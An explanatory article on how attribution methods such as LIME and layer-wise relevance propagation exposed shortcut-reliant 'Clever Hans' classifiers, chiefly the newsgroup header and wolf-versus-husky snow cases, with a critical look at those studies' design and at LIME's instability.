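# How explanation methods exposed "Clever Hans" image and text classifiers, 2016 to 2019

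## Why a high test score can hide the wrong reason

Machine learning models sometimes reach high scores by relying on cues their makers did not intend them to learn. An image classifier may recognise an animal by the landscape behind it, and a text classifier may recognise a topic by a line in the message header. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the task is about. A model whose good test score depends on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

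Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups used attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, to expose shortcuts in classifiers. In the best-known cases, the classifier relied on snow behind wolves, a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs, or the header of a newsgroup post.

### What a classifier learns and what the test measures

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. Developers collect examples, label each one correctly, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal values until its predictions match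 most of the labels. They do not write the rule that turns inputs into scores.

The labels carry very little information about how to do the task. The 2024 survey of shortcut research *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The training procedure receives images and labels, neither of which defines a waterbird. Since waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, a rule about the background can fit the labels about as well as a rule about the bird.

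Developers set part of the data aside at random before training, then measure the share of correct predictions on it, called held-out accuracy. This guards well against memorising, because a model that has only stored its training examples will fail on new ones. But a random split also makes the two parts alike, including in any shortcuts they contain. If 98% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass, roughly 98% of those in the test set will too.

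In a hypothetical test set, 98 of 100 cow photographs show grass, but only 2 of 100 photographs of other animals do. A model that predicts "cow" whenever grass is present scores 98%, about the same as a model that responds to the animal itself and errs on about one photograph in fifty.

| Photographs | Number | Correct, grass model | Correct, animal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 98 | 98 | 96 |
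| Cow, no grass | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other animal, grass | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other animal, no grass | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| **Whole test set** | **200** | **196 (98%)** | **196 (98%)** |
| New set without grass (100 cows, 100 others) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 196 (98%) |

Both models score 98%, so a developer who has only that number cannot choose between them. On the new photographs, however, the grass model misses every cow and does no better than chance. A larger test set from the same source would not help, because it would have the same proportion of exceptions. The models do differ on the four exceptional photographs, but a developer would see this only by sorting the test set by grass, which requires already suspecting grass. Even then, four photographs are weak evidence. Delzer and Bender (2026) had this difficulty when they compared ways of correcting such models in *Reproducibility study on how to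 find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The data they held back for choosing between models contained so few exceptions that the choice became unreliable.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this effect with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the original test, so no amount of testing on images with that layout could have distinguished them.

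Training can settle on a shortcut even when the intended rule would do equally well. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains this partly by training's tendency to favour whichever rule is easier to learn, and by a large model's ability to memorise the few examples the easy rule gets wrong. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the shortcut predicts the labels better than the intended features do. For example, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and the ink could reflect knowledge that the picture of the lesion lacked, so the most accurate model on those photographs would have to use it. In the second, the intended features would be enough, but many different models score equally well on the held-out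 data, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues found that models which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training could score equally well on held-out data but behave quite differently when tested on altered data.

Held-out accuracy properly estimates a classifier's average performance on further data from the same source, but it is not evidence about the rule the classifier uses. Accuracy can be very high even when the rule is wrong. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), for example, recounts that Liu and colleagues reported nearly 100% accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease from a set of speech recordings, using only the silent segments.

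### The horse

In the early 1900s a horse named Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right, even when strangers asked the questions. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) describes tests in which Hans had to tap out written numbers. He was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. Hans was watching the questioner, who unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking and jerked their head up slightly once the taps reached the right number.

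Hans's correct answers are like a classifier's held-out accuracy, and the questioner's posture is like the shortcut. Thousands of spectators had seen Hans answer correctly, but more correct answers under the same conditions would not have shown how he did it. Pfungst made progress by removing the suspected help. The equivalent for a classifier is an intervention test, in which researchers delete a suspected cue from an input, or insert it, and check whether the prediction changes.

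### Three ways to trace a prediction back to the input

An intervention test requires first guessing which feature the classifier relies on, and in a photograph that could be any patch of pixels. Attribution methods narrow the search by scoring how much each part of an input (a pixel, an image patch, a word) contributed to one prediction. The scores form a heatmap when drawn over the image in colour.

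Explaining one prediction at a time matters because a modern classifier can depend on different features in different inputs. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the wheelhouse is the important feature for some ships and the sails or the bow for others. Averaging the heatmaps of all the ships only highlights the centre of the picture.

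Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, sort the methods into three families.

Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the classifier's output changes. The simplest one covers one patch of the image at a time, reruns the classifier, and records how far the class score drops. Patches that cause a large drop receive a high attribution score. The review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) counts the occlusion maps of Zeiler and colleagues among the earliest explanations of this kind. Perturbation methods don't need access to the model's internals, so they work on almost any classifier. LIME, the method behind the newsgroup and wolf cases, is also a perturbation method. It fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. A drawback of covering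 patches is that a grey square is unusual in a photograph, so the square itself may cause some of the drop.

An input gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when each input value changes slightly. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) proposed using it to explain single predictions. According to the paper, decision trees were then the only classifiers that gave reasons for individual cases. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied a similar technique to deep image networks, where one backward pass is enough to produce a saliency map, a heatmap of gradient sizes.

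A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, which are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. Raw gradients in deep networks are also noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient changed much faster than the prediction.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a classifier's output score backwards through the network to the input pixels. At each layer, LRP divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the classifier's output. A positive pixel score marks evidence for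 the class, and a negative one marks evidence against it. Gradients also travel backwards through the network, but they are rates of change rather than shares of the score. The paper defines LRP by constraints that more than one set of rules can satisfy, so two researchers using LRP may get somewhat different heatmaps.

### From a heatmap to a better model

A heatmap's usefulness depends on whether it describes the model accurately, whether a person notices the shortcut in it, and whether anyone can then repair the model. The cases differ on these points.

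It is difficult to judge whether an explanation is true because "contribution" has no single meaning, so two methods can disagree without either being mistaken. Deng and colleagues give a toy example in which a scene classifier adds three points to the score for "study room" when a book is present, and two more when a book, a desk and a lamp appear together. With all three in view, the score is five. An occlusion method assigns each object the points lost when it is covered, which gives the book five, the desk two and the lamp two, a total of nine points for a score of five. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over many combinations of covered objects, divides the two shared points equally among the three objects and gives the book three and two thirds.

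Explanation methods differ widely when applied to real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and they warn against treating an attribution score as the effect of changing a feature. An intervention test is therefore stronger evidence than a heatmap alone. If deleting the grass from a photograph doesn't change the prediction, the model did not need the grass for that photograph, even if the heatmap highlighted it.

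Even an accurate heatmap has to be interpreted by a person. Bach and colleagues meant theirs for a human expert, who would check whether the classifier's decision was valid, but the expert can only object to what looks wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with models that verifiably relied on shortcuts the experimenters had planted. The explanations they tried were ineffective when the user did not know the shortcut beforehand, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the model was not using.

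After finding the shortcut, developers still have to repair the classifier. They can collect new data, edit the cue out of the old data, or change the training procedure, for instance by penalising large input gradients in regions that should not matter. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on image classifiers with scarce data and very strong shortcuts. Methods that built on explanations generally did better, but four of the five needed labels recording which images carried the cue. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and the automated substitute they tried, which groups heatmaps by similarity, worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very few.

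## The newsgroup classifier that read message headers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and applied it to a classifier that sorted internet posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier labeled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. But when LIME explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. They came from the message header, the block of technical lines above the text of a post.

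### How LIME explains one prediction

A complicated classifier may not follow any rule simple enough for a person to read, so LIME fits a small linear model to its behaviour around one input. It first divides the input into parts that can be turned on or off. These are the distinct words in a text, or the superpixels in an image, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels that LIME greys out as a unit. The classifier may use different features internally, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation uses only parts that a person can recognise. The rest of the procedure has five steps.

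1. LIME makes altered copies of the input x by choosing at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (April 2016) gives the example of "I hate this movie", which yields copies such as "I hate movie" and "I movie". Each copy has two forms: the altered text z, and a list z′ with a 1 for every part that is on and a 0 for every part that is off.
2. LIME runs the classifier f on each copy and records f(z), the probability of the class it is explaining.
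3. Each copy receives a weight for its closeness to the original, Πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. An unaltered copy has distance 0 and weight 1.
4. LIME chooses K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, parts enter the model one at a time, and LIME keeps the first K.
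5. Lasso also shrinks the weights of the parts it keeps, so LIME fits those K weights again by ordinary least squares, still counting close copies more than distant ones.

These steps approximate the solution to an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of { L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g) }

L(f, g, Πₓ) = Σ Πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of the input x, and G is the set of simple models LIME can choose from. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, where g(z′) adds up the weights of the parts that are on. L measures local unfaithfulness by summing the squared differences between the simple model and the classifier over all the copies, each multiplied by its closeness weight. Ω measures complexity. It is zero for a model with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other, so an explanation can have at most K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too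 long, so LIME uses Lasso as a shortcut.

### A worked example with three words

Suppose a post consists of the words "Posting", "Host" and "God", and a hypothetical classifier outputs the probability that the post is about atheism. Let D² be the number of deleted words and σ about 1.2, so that each deletion halves the weight of a copy. (For real text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.) With three words, LIME could try all eight combinations of kept and deleted words.

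| Words left in the copy | Classifier's output | Closeness weight | Fitted linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting, Host, God | 0.64 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Posting, Host | 0.84 | 1/2 | 0.82 |
| Posting, God | 0.46 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Host, God | 0.28 | 1/2 | 0.32 |
| Posting | 0.66 | 1/4 | 0.70 |
| Host | 0.48 | 1/4 | 0.52 |
| God | 0.28 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| (none) | 0.48 | 1/8 | 0.40 |

The weighted least-squares fit has a constant of 0.40 and weights of +0.30 for "Posting", +0.12 for "Host" and −0.20 for "God". According to these weights, "Posting" is the main reason for the atheism prediction and "God" counts against it.

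Deleting "Host" from the full post lowers the classifier's output by 0.18, from 0.64 to 0.46, but deleting it after "Posting" has been removed changes nothing. A linear model has only one weight per word, so it cannot express this dependence. The weight for "Host", 0.12, is the closeness-weighted average of the two effects. If K were 2, Lasso would keep only "Posting" and "God", and the explanation would omit "Host" even though the classifier responds to it.

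A text with 20 distinct words has more than a million on/off combinations, so LIME tests only a sample of them. By default, the software makes 5,000 copies of the text (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). Most of the running time goes into querying the classifier. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

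### Choosing which explanations to show

Each explanation covers only one prediction, and a person judging the whole classifier has time to read only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small set of explanations that differ from one another.

The procedure starts by explaining every input in a collection and recording the results in a table W, with one row per input and one column per word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of word j's weight in the explanation of input i. The overall importance of word j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), which is high for words that help explain many predictions. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them. Each word counts only once, so adding a second explanation with the same words does not increase coverage.

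The aim is to find the set of at most B explanations with the highest coverage. Searching all possible sets is impractical for large collections, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever explanation increases coverage most. In a toy example by Ribeiro and colleagues with five documents and five words, the algorithm picks the second document, skips the third because its words have already appeared, and takes the fifth because all of its words are new. The two chosen documents cover four of the five words.

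Coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds less the more the set already contains. Repeatedly adding the explanation that increases coverage most therefore guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage. The guarantee concerns coverage of words that LIME weighted heavily across the collection, so a shortcut that matters in only a handful of documents could easily be left out. Ribeiro and colleagues left the procedure for images to future work because a superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, whereas "Posting" is the same word in every post.

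### The header words

The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 messages from 20 internet discussion groups that researchers often use to compare text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used the atheism and Christianity groups, which should be hard to tell apart because they share much of their vocabulary. Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw a curved boundary between two classes. It has no simple list of word weights that a developer could read.

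After seeing "Posting" in an explanation, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those were in the atheism class. According to the blog post, only two Christianity posts in the training data contained it. In the test data, the word appeared in almost 20% of the posts, and again only two of them were from the Christianity class.

The word "Posting" cannot account for the 94% accuracy by itself, since about four fifths of the posts do not contain it. The classifier must have used other words for those posts, and some were just as unrelated to the topic. Ribeiro and colleagues found that after they removed the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often, such as "Keith".

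The blog post also reports an intervention test on a random forest that scored 92.4% on the same two groups. The forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME assigned weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", another header word. If the weights are accurate, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.31, and the blog post reports that it does. This is good evidence that the forest used the header to classify that message, but it doesn't show how many other predictions depended on headers.

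Scikit-learn's developers knew about the headers before LIME. In an earlier release of the widely used Python library, the documentation page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* warned that a header line called NNTP-Posting-Host appeared more often in some groups than in others. Its example used Naive Bayes, a simple classifier with one weight per word for each class, so printing the ten highest-weighted words for each group was enough to expose several shortcuts. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, the note on the code change that let users strip the headers, listed "nntp", "posting" and "host" among the most informative features for many classifiers.

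The documentation also reports how removing headers, signatures and quoted passages affected the classifier's F-score on four of the groups. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a class's posts the classifier finds with how often its predictions of that class are right. It was 0.88 on the full posts and fell to 0.78 when the developers stripped the test posts. It fell to 0.73 when they stripped the training posts too, but they also switched to another variant of Naive Bayes, which may explain part of the second fall.

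Using LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues rediscovered a known shortcut in a kind of model whose weights nobody could simply print. This was still useful, because looking at the data had often failed to reveal the shortcut. They cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset and did not notice the problem. The shortcut mostly produced correct answers, so examining mistakes was a poor way to find it.

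### Testing the classifier on web pages

To find out how much the shortcuts mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected text on the same subject without the newsgroups' peculiarities: 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, taken from a web directory and lists compiled by people. They also trained a second SVM on the newsgroup data after removing by hand many of the words that would not generalise.

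| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The two tests rank the classifiers in opposite orders. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would choose the original model, which beats guessing by only about seven percentage points on the web pages.

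The headers don't account for all of the uncleaned classifier's fall from 94.0% to 57.3%. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in length, style and vocabulary, and the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points when tested on web pages. The gap of nearly 12 points between the two classifiers on the same web pages is better evidence of the headers' effect, because the classifiers differ only in whether their training data had been cleaned. But the cleaning also removed other words, so even that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the headers.

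### Checking LIME against known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's accuracy on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers simple enough that they knew which words each one used. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, and counted how many of those words LIME identified. On average, it identified over 90% for both types of model and both sets of reviews. However, these classifiers were unusually simple, and the score did not penalise LIME for also listing words that had no influence.

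They then planted ten artificial words in the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so it helped to predict the label. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both classes and no longer helped. The researchers trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A simulated user then read a few explanations from each forest, distrusted every prediction that depended on an artificial word from those explanations, and picked the forest with fewer such predictions.

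LIME with submodular pick led the simulated user to the better forest more often than the other methods did, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. But the simulated user recognised every artificial word it was shown, so the experiment measured whether the shortcut appeared in the explanations, not whether a real person would notice it.

### Crowd workers choose and repair a classifier

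Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroups again for their experiments with people. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning.

In one experiment, workers compared the original classifier with the cleaned one and said which would perform better in the real world. They saw the posts and both classifiers' explanations side by side, but not the accuracy scores. Each worker saw six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or a greedy method that deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, and the posts were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers.

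Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four settings. Submodular pick improved their choices considerably over random selection, and LIME did better than the greedy method under both selection methods. But every group saw explanations, so the experiment did not measure how well people would have chosen after reading the posts alone. The workers also knew they had to choose between two classifiers, which is easier than deciding whether a single classifier is sound. Ribeiro and colleagues tried that harder task separately, with photographs of wolves and huskies.

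In the other newsgroup experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier by deleting words. Each worker saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. In the first round, the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of ten workers, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then examined each of these ten classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, so they could not choose words to suit that test.

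Accuracy on the web pages rose as the workers deleted words, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random selection. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds for each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. Workers removed about 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection. They largely agreed on the 200 words, with at least half of the workers selecting 174 of them and all of the workers selecting 68.

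*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of how people correct text classifiers using explanations, opens with this experiment as an example. The result is encouraging because the repair was quick and needed no specialist knowledge. However, no group of workers tried to clean the classifier without LIME, for example from a list of common words in each class, where "Posting" might have looked just as irrelevant. The task also suited human judgment unusually well, since anyone can see that a header word or a stranger's first name has little to do with religion. Deleting a word from the training data is also much simpler than deleting a visual cue from thousands of photographs.

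### Where the explanations can go wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts it switches on and off. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no superpixel is responsible, since the tone covers the whole image. LIME could miss such a shortcut even if the classifier depended on it completely. Second, LIME uses a linear model, and if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no set of weights that describes it well. The weight for "Host" in the three-word example shows a mild case of this.

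Altered copies can also look quite unlike real inputs, and other researchers later exploited this to build models that deceive LIME.

Two runs of LIME on the same input can produce different explanations because the copies are random. *Green LIME* (2025), which reviews proposed changes to the method, calls this instability the most frequent point of critique. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies little weight.

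Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on newsgroup posts by running it 100 times on each. For one post from the electronics and cryptography comparison, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For a post from the atheism and Christianity groups, the chosen words could differ between runs, and many of the frequent ones were uninformative.

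When LIME highlights an uninformative word, the classifier may really have relied on it, as it did on "Posting", so the word is not necessarily LIME's error. A stable explanation also doesn't mean that the classifier is sound. Zhang and colleagues considered the three words from the cryptography post relevant and thought they made the model look credible, but "sternlight" appears to be a poster's surname and "netcom" an internet provider. If so, these two words are the same sort of shortcut as "Keith".

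They also tested LIME on artificial data where they knew which features were important in each region. With the default settings, LIME tended to select features that mattered across the whole dataset and miss those that mattered near the input. In one region, LIME found the right features when they drew the altered copies from a range ten times narrower.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang measured the instability on medical data in *S-LIME* (2021). They used LIME to find the five most important features behind one prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Over 100 runs with 1,000 copies each, only three features appeared consistently. They also compared pairs of runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0.25 for two five-feature lists that share two features. For lists of one to five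 features, the average index was between 0.59 and 1.0 on the breast cancer data, but between 0.17 and 0.37 for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs.

Lasso makes the problem worse. When two features matter almost equally, chance variation in the sample determines which one enters the model first, and the other may not appear at all. Zhou and colleagues test at each step whether the leading feature is ahead by more than chance would explain, and generate more copies if it isn't. This raised the average for the sepsis network to at least 0.78, but it required more queries, up to 100,000 copies for one explanation in that experiment. *BayLIME* (2020) says that limiting the number of queries is the best way to make LIME faster, but that repeated explanations then agree less.

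The finding about "Posting" is fairly safe from this criticism because the word counts support it independently of LIME. A user who runs LIME once on an unfamiliar dataset has no such support. Fixing the random seed would make the explanation repeatable, but it wouldn't remove any chance effects in that sample.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights for text settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, although their proof requires a number that rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. They also proved that these fixed values are sensible for simple models. For a linear classifier, for example, a word's weight is approximately its coefficient multiplied by its value in the document. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had reached a similar result for a version of LIME that works on tables of numbers, but found that poorly chosen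 settings could make it miss important features.

The kernel width σ is the most troublesome of these settings. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), a wider kernel makes explanations more stable but less faithful to the classifier's behaviour near the input. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their experiments, the word "came" counted against the prediction with a narrow kernel and in favour of it with the default one.

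## The wolf classifier that detected snow

For the harder task of judging a single classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues used one that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow. They deliberately built in this shortcut to see whether people would notice it. The classifier became one of the best-known examples of a Clever Hans predictor.

### How the classifier was made to fail

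Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through a pre-trained Inception network and kept the values from its first max-pooling layer. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood of the image, and a layer this early mostly responds to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. They then used these values to train a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability.

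Snow was easy to learn because it predicted the label in all 20 photographs. Values from an early layer also describe the brightness and texture of each part of a picture far better than they describe an animal's face.

The researchers then checked the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers say they "trained this bad classifier intentionally." They report no accuracy for these photographs, so the example, unlike the newsgroup classifier, doesn't show that a high test score can hide a shortcut.

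### What 27 graduate students noticed

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people who already understood that a model can pick up a misleading correlation.

Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labelled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the superpixels that contributed most to each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

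Because the answers were free text, three independent evaluators read them, and the majority decided whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

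Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They also report only totals, not how many students changed their answer in each direction. This omission hardly matters for the snow result. Even in the least favourable case, in which 15 students added snow to their answers and two dropped it, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker. If ten students lost trust and three gained it, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eleven.

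### What the students' answers support

The best evidence that the explanations were true of the classifier comes from how Ribeiro and colleagues trained and tested it, rather than from the students. They chose training photographs that would make it rely on snow, and 60 further photographs confirmed that it did. When LIME highlighted snow, it therefore agreed with what they had established without LIME. However, the paper shows only one explanation from this experiment, for the husky on snow, and does not report how many of the others highlighted snow.

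The study's design leaves several doubts about whether the students' answers show that people can use such explanations. Twelve students named snow before they had seen any explanation, although they also speculated about other patterns. The ten photographs were unusually helpful because snow matched the classifier's answer in all of them, including both errors, so a careful student could work out the rule from the predictions alone. A random sample from a collection in which nearly every wolf stands on snow might contain no exceptions.

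The study also had no control group. The same students answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, and some might have thought of snow on a second look unaided. Showing them new material and then asking again whether they trusted the algorithm may also have hinted that something was wrong. A comparison group that looked twice without explanations, or with meaningless ones, would have separated these effects from the effect of LIME.

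The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the fall in trust could mean that they recognised a bad model, or that explanations make people more suspicious of any model. A useful explanation should lower trust in the snow classifier without changing trust in a good one, and this experiment tested only the first effect.

Snow is also a nearly ideal shortcut for LIME to expose, since anyone can see and name it and it fills whole superpixels. The students' success is little evidence that LIME would help people find shortcuts such as a sepia tone.

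Despite these limits, the explanations probably helped people who knew some machine learning to settle on an obvious shortcut that many of them already half suspected. The experiment is not evidence that LIME uncovers shortcuts nobody knows about, because the experimenters knew about this one from the start.

### How retellings changed the story

Later accounts often leave out that the classifier was deliberately trained to be bad. A logistic regression learned the snow rule from 20 photographs picked to teach it, and Inception only supplied the input values. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, write that LIME showed an Inception-V3 model's reliance on snow for identifying wolves, which a reader would take to mean that LIME found a hidden flaw in a well-known network. The original paper may have encouraged the mix-up, since its discussion of the results says "the neural network" was using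 snow.

In their talks, the researchers presented the story as a surprise. In the slides for *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, Singh shows the audience some wolf and husky predictions, asks "Adopt or not?" and remarks that there is "Only 1 mistake!" Singh then shows the explanations, with the line "We've built a great snow detector". This puts the audience in the students' position, which teaches the point well. But Singh never mentions in the slides' text that the flaw was deliberate, so anyone who learned of the case this way could easily believe it was an accident.

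Because the wolf classifier was a staged test rather than an accident, it is not evidence that such shortcuts arise in ordinary work or that attribution methods catch them when they do.

### A re-creation with new photographs

*Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, tried to reproduce the explanations. Van Busschbach did not have the original photographs and collected 30 new ones from Google Images, 20 for training and 10 for testing. Every wolf picture had snow in its lower half, and none of the husky pictures did. The thesis wrongly says that the original features came from a "soft-max" layer, which normally outputs a network's class probabilities. This did not affect the re-creation, because van Busschbach trained a logistic regression directly on the colour values of the pixels.

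That classifier got seven of the ten test photographs right, so it had learned the shortcut imperfectly. The thesis then examines LIME's explanations for three pictures:

- For a wolf on snow, LIME highlighted snow in the lower half and also the wolf's brown leg. Most of the training wolves had a part of their body in that spot.
- For a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, LIME highlighted mostly snow, including a white patch at the upper left.
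- For a husky without snow, LIME highlighted nothing, because every superpixel had a weight of zero.

The explanation was blank because LIME can grey out patches of an image but cannot add snow. The classifier labelled every altered copy of the snowless husky "husky", so the linear model had no differences to explain. If LIME had used the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels, the weights would probably not have been exactly zero, but there would still have been no snow to remove. A method that only removes things has trouble showing that a classifier predicts "husky" because snow is missing. In the original experiment, too, the clearest clues would have come from the photographs that contained snow.

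The highlighted patches also shifted when van Busschbach changed the random seed, the number of altered copies, or the colour of the switched-off patches from grey to black. That colour matters because the shortcut is itself a colour. Snow remained recognisable in the explanations throughout, but van Busschbach doubts that a subtler shortcut would have. The thesis included only three explained pictures and no human participants, so it supports the original explanations only in general terms.

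### Later experiments with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned the husky and wolf task into a controlled experiment with 242 online participants. They trained an Inception network on a similarly biased set of photographs. They asked participants to predict the model's answers rather than say whether they trusted it, reasoning that someone who understands a model's rule should be able to apply it to new pictures.

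In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new photographs without explanations. The model was wrong on half of the photographs, so a person who just named the animal would score about 50%. Some participants studied the predictions alone, and others also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. A control group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in each photograph, which did not depend on the model. Colin and colleagues point out that the original LIME study had no such control, and that without one, explanations might seem to help only because they keep people engaged.

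By the last session, people without explanations correctly predicted the model's output 62.9% of the time and the control group 61.4%. The group with Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, reached 84.1%. Occlusion (78.1%) and SmoothGrad (78.0%), which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, also did reliably better than no explanation across the three sessions. The other three methods, which did not include LIME, ended between 67.9% and 73.3%, and their advantage could have been due to chance.

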